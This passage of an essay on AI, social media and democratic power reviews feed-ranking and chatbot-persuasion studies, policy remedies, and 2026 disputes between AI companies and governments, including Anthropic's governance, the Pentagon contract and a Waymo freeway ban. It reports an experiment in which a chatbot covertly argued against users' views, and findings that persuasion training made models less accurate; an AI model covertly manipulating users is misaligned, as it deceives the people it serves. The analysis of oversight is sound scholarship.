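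These studies also complicate the claim that companies run hostile feeds for profit. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people with the altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.32 minutes more on X. If a less hostile feed costs a company so little, or even earns it money, greed alone is a poor explanation for keeping the hostile one. Indifference may be part of the answer, which would fit Acemoglu and Johnson's complaint about the industry's vision. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the altered feeds, and a company might reasonably fear losing them later.

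### Chatbots that argue

AI companies are now part of the public forum too. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) cites Pew figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them. She reported before the 2026 midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

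Chatbots are very persuasive in experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect, which weakens the case that cheap personal data enables political manipulation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

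Newer AI models are more persuasive than skilled people. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the models' advantage at about 5 points over nearly 20,000 conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their attitudes.

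All of this comes from conversations that researchers arranged, and Tadepalli sees no evidence of persuasion on this scale outside such studies. Kalla (2026) offers a reason in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He gave some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. However, people can leave a conversation that openly tries to persuade them, and a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up has few chances to argue.

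A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company pushed millions of users the same way. But Kalla's result is the best available evidence on covert persuasion in everyday use, and it suggests that a company probably can't yet secretly change its users' minds at will. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in experiments that a general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade, so users may also have a simple defence.

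### Talking politics and organising

The claim that people become less able to form a union, join a protest or build a civic association matters most for the corridor, but it is the least tested because none of these experiments measured it.

The limited evidence is mixed. In the gossip model, political news disappears once distrust is high enough, but 32% of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw were about politics or social issues. The researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics, so the average user sees less. A feed can also be full of politics when most users never discuss it, because a few very active accounts can write most of the political posts.

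Platforms can mobilise people too. *Opinion dynamics* mentions a large Facebook experiment on how seeing that friends have voted motivates people to vote. On X, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share of people following political activists from 12.0% to 14.4%, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company that can help people organise can also choose whom to help, which is a reason to watch it closely even when participation rises.

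Hostility between parties is a poor measure of organising, since it can mobilise supporters on both sides. It is more of an obstacle to broad coalitions, like the one between Swedish workers and farmers in the Depression. The most relevant result here may be that the altered feeds in Stray and colleagues' study raised general trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. In the gossip model, more trust means a lower q and more political news. But the increase was small, and the study found no improvement in news knowledge or in empathy for the other party.

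In *AI and democracy*, Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI could also strengthen citizens. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did. In 2016, activists in Brazil started a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament for the public to examine. Here the Red Queen effect favours society, because a few volunteers could do checking that would otherwise need a large staff. Page adds the condition that AI companies have little central influence over what the models tell people.

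### Taxing, suing and owning

Acemoglu and Johnson want a tax on digital advertising to make holding people's attention less profitable. Its effect would depend on whether platforms changed how they earn money. Suppose a platform can earn $12 a year per user from advertising or $10 from subscriptions. A 20% tax on advertising revenue cuts the $12 to $9.60, so subscriptions become the better choice. If subscriptions would bring in only $5, the platform keeps advertising and still profits from holding as much attention as it can, though it has somewhat less reason to spend money on attracting more. Subscriptions would also harm democracy by excluding people who cannot afford them from the forum.

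Acemoglu and Johnson would also repeal Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Repeal would help people harmed by false posts. It would do little about polarisation, because expressing contempt for the other party is usually legal. Companies that feared lawsuits might also delete more lawful posts, which would increase their control over what people see. A narrower law could remove the protection only for posts that a platform's own algorithm had promoted. This would target the company's decisions and give it less reason to police everything its users write than full repeal would.

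In his VoxEU column, Acemoglu goes further and proposes a "precautionary regulatory principle". Regulators would slow the use of AI in advance wherever its harms would be politically or socially hard to reverse, and he names political discourse as a prime candidate. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects, which is a good argument for this principle. But most other measured effects are small, which is a reason to keep such rules modest.

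Data ownership, their third remedy, would let people charge for information that companies now take without paying. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2022), in *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, also wants democratic control, as Acemoglu does, but argues that individual rights cannot provide it. Machine learning mostly uses data to find patterns that hold across many people. Once a company has learned from other people's data how people like Ann behave, her right to withhold her own data protects her very little.

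Acemoglu's own model supports the objection. Ann owned her data and still sold them for about $1. An association that bargained for both her and Ben could hold out for $20, but it would have less bargaining power if enough similar people outside it sold their data.

Kasy therefore wants the public to decide what companies may use data for and what their algorithms should maximise. He suggests making companies disclose their algorithms' objectives. This is simpler than explaining how an algorithm reached each decision, and it lets voters debate the objectives. A government that chose the objectives would gain power over the forum where citizens criticise it. Letting users choose among rankings made by outsiders would avoid that danger. Stray and colleagues' browser extension is evidence that outsiders can reorder a platform's feed, although the researchers assigned rankings at random instead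 of letting users choose, and could not change feeds on phones.

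## AI companies and governments in 2026: who can stop whom

Every remedy for the harms of automation and social media assumes that a government can make a large technology company obey. Four episodes in 2026 tested that assumption. Each raises the questions of who decides, who can refuse or reverse the decision, and whether the people affected gain or lose bargaining strength.

### Who controls Anthropic

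Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Its new investors got a share of any profits but almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote |
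| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' majority, which ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once used to slow down hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

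The trust has no financial stake in the company and could in principle restrain the founders. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose most of the directors, give advice, and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

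Outside investors would probably have used more votes to ask for more profit, so their limited voting power is no great loss to liberty. It matters more that the people affected by Claude have no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people affected and the company's stated mission. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, but gives the other people affected no such right. Customers who dislike Claude can switch to a rival model, but a clerk whose employer has replaced her with Claude does not have that option.

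Formal powers can also fail when somebody uses them. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the *de jure* power to fire him, but employees and investors had *de facto* power because they could take their labour and money elsewhere.

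California's attorney general has since obtained a stronger check through an agreement reached in October 2025. It allows a safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, adds that Altman or someone he designates still makes ordinary release decisions. It is unclear who would make the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board about a release.

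### Companies that set their own limits

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies called for limits on AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

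Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved. The companies would agree on the limits together and show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

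The exchange closely resembles the vision oligarchy that Acemoglu and Johnson describe. A few insiders were discussing which number should be used to govern the progress of a technology that will affect everybody. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf had already objected to an earlier essay by Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. As the leader, the company would benefit from a slowdown that preserved the current order.

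Still, a company trying to escape the state would be unlikely to ask it for legislation. The companies may also need the government's help to carry out their plans, because American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. They are more like an elite lobbying for rules it can accept than a rival state.

AI companies' voluntary limits are weak because each company can reverse its own decision and the first delay is short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's October filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic then acted alone, but gave up little by doing so. A longer pause could give legislators and civic groups time to catch up, and the Red Queen effect makes that time valuable.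 Few legislatures can do much in six weeks.

### A subpoena and a freeway ban

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

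California acted faster against Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet. Several of its cars had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported, although its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later.

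Waymo said that nobody had been hurt. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. There is reason to doubt that the ban made the roads safer, but it is clear evidence that a state government can stop a very rich company from doing something profitable, even when the company can cite a good safety record.

The difference in speed comes largely from the law. Waymo needs California's permission to operate, so officials can stop its cars first and hear its arguments afterwards. The FTC has to show that a company broke the law, and it has to get much of the evidence from the company itself, because a flaw in a model's safeguards is harder to see than a car on a closed road. A subpoena makes a company answer questions, but it gives the people affected no say over what the company builds next.

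### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The conflict that looks most like one between rival powers began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

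Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to reconstruct what followed. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defence contractors that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

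The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

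Anthropic and the Pentagon could each refuse the other's terms, but neither could force the other to give in. Anthropic kept its terms and lost the customer. It could afford to, because the contract was worth about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. A small supplier that depended on the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse. The department got rid of a supplier it did not trust, but a court found that one of its two attempts to do so broke the law. This evidence suggests that the company is strong and the state is stronger, though still partly constrained by law.

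The department's position has a reasonable democratic defence, because voters can replace the politicians who write the laws on surveillance and weapons, but not Amodei. But a promise to use a model lawfully protects citizens only as well as the law does. Where the law is weak, a supplier's refusal adds protection, though the company can later change its terms, as it had already done for other national security uses.

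### When companies strengthen the state

Another model in "Harms of AI" explains why the surveillance clause matters. In the model, a government that fears protests makes concessions to prevent them. AI that helps the government identify protesters makes protest riskier, so fewer people are willing to join and the government concedes less.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a policy does 10 units of harm to each citizen, and the government can reduce the harm by making concessions. A citizen protests if the remaining harm exceeds her expected punishment, which is her chance of being identified multiplied by what she would lose. That loss is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population, and the government can survive protests by up to 30% of citizens.

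It therefore has to deter everyone who would lose more than 30. If the chance of identification is 10%, someone who would lose 30 expects a punishment of 3. The government can leave 3 units of harm in place and must concede the other 7.

| Chance of identifying a protester | Harm the government can leave | Concession it must make |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 7 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 9 | 1 |
| One third or more | 10 | 0 |

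The share of citizens willing to protest stays at 30% across the first three rows, while citizens lose most of their influence. Counting protesters would not reveal this loss. Similarly, in the workplace model, workers lose influence over owners while they still have jobs.

Legal protection can offset some of the loss. If courts halved what every protester stood to lose, a government with a 30% chance of identifying protesters could leave only 4.5 units of harm in place and would have to concede 5.5. Better surveillance is therefore most dangerous where a government can also punish people freely. The model leaves out elections and assumes that only the government has the new technology, although citizens can use AI too.

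Anthropic helped keep the chance of identification low by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. This is the opposite of the partnership between companies and governments that Acemoglu fears. But the refusal achieves little if another company supplies the same tool, and citizens who rely on the refusal for protection depend on a company they do not control.

### Three other readings

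*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The paper warns of two opposite dangers. A state could use AGI to watch and control its people and become a despotic Leviathan. Or people and organisations outside the state could gain so much from AGI that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern, leaving an absent Leviathan.

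The paper identifies three channels. One is the automation of decisions now left to officials' discretion. A police officer or benefits clerk can hesitate over a cruel order or refuse it, and software can remove that obstacle. The other two are the reorganisation of government agencies around whole systems and changes in how citizens tell the government what they want. The proposed remedies include privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of automated decisions and rules that can adapt as the technology changes.

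The Pentagon dispute fits the first danger better than the second, because a government department demanded fewer limits on a powerful tool and punished the company that refused. None of the four episodes looks like a state losing the ability to govern, since Waymo obeyed California and Anthropic went to court. But the second danger covers any group with access to the technology, including criminals and hackers, so the good behaviour of a few large companies is weak evidence against it.

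In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make the more radical proposal of treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They track five kinds of power among the four: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They argue that the law keeps treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, so concentrations of power go unnoticed until too late. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or persons.

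Their scheme treats companies as a separate actor, which the corridor does not. Its fourth actor, the software itself, is less useful here. People made every important decision about Anthropic's shares, the proposed limits, the subpoenas and the Pentagon contract. The Waymo episode is the best case for counting software as an actor, because no person decided to steer a car around the highway patrol. Yet California solved the problem of responsibility by restricting the company. Treating the software as a separate actor could help a company blame its product.

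The libertarian reply to Acemoglu and Johnson is that technology companies are already well restrained. In *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review for Reason magazine, Barthold (2023) thinks Acemoglu and Johnson overlook "the many competing power centers with which tech firms must contend", including hostile journalists and numerous pressure groups. He adds that they are members of an elite themselves, with conventional elite opinions about what everyone else should build.

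Events since then have strengthened his first point. In a single year, AI companies faced a federal regulator, a state government, the Pentagon and two courts. But nearly all of these opponents were parts of government, so these cases show that the state can restrain companies and provide much less evidence about whether ordinary people can. The opponents also mostly acted on what companies had already sold or put on the road. None of them had any say in whether Anthropic delayed its next model, or for how long.

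Like Noah Smith, Barthold doubts that anyone can pick out the better technologies in advance. He asks how a planner could have encouraged the software behind Airbnb, which Acemoglu and Johnson praise, while discouraging the software of Kronos, a staff-scheduling company they condemn. His objection is much weaker against limits on particular uses, such as bans on unpredictable shifts or mass surveillance.

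### Competition and acting early

Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Acemoglu (2021) goes further and lists the "futility of relying on competition" among his themes in slides published by the Bank for International Settlements.

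Competition works best when the person harmed is the customer, who can take her money elsewhere, but many of the harms that concern Acemoglu fall on people other than the customer. A second social media platform could buy Ann's and Ben's data as cheaply as the first, and a second maker of office software would also sell to employers who want to cut their payroll.

In the Pentagon dispute, competition helped the government more than it helped citizens. A department with several possible suppliers can replace one that objects to surveillance. A sole supplier could have refused without being replaced, but it would also have had dangerous power over the armed forces.

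Breaking up large companies has similar limits. Barthold accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of wanting to do it without caring whether Google offers the best search engine, and he notes that current antitrust standards cover quality and innovation as well as price. His charge is a little unfair, because "Power and Progress" treats break-ups as a supplement to redirecting technology. A smaller company has less money for lobbying, which is good for democracy. But if an AI company were split in two, the halves might race each other, and one more company would have to join any agreement to slow down.

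Acemoglu proposes regulating early instead, as his precautionary principle would do for political debate on social media. His reason is political as well as technical, since workers who have lost their bargaining power, or citizens who are afraid to protest, would struggle to demand regulation afterwards.

Suppose that over the next ten years a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30 a year. Waiting a year would reveal which. If society can still ban a harmful technology after a year of use, adopting it at once is worth 74 on average and waiting is worth 72. If the people it harms would by then be too weak to win a ban, adopting it at once is worth only 20, much less than waiting.

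The calculation assumes that society learns something by waiting. People often discover a technology's harms only by using it, in which case delay just postpones the benefits. Small trials and revocable permits like Waymo's would help. The principle also gives more power to regulators, and the state they work for may want the surveillance tools for itself, so the principle has to apply to the government's own use of AI. Congress could start by prohibiting the mass surveillance of Americans with AI. The prohibition would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and no company could negotiate it away in a contract.
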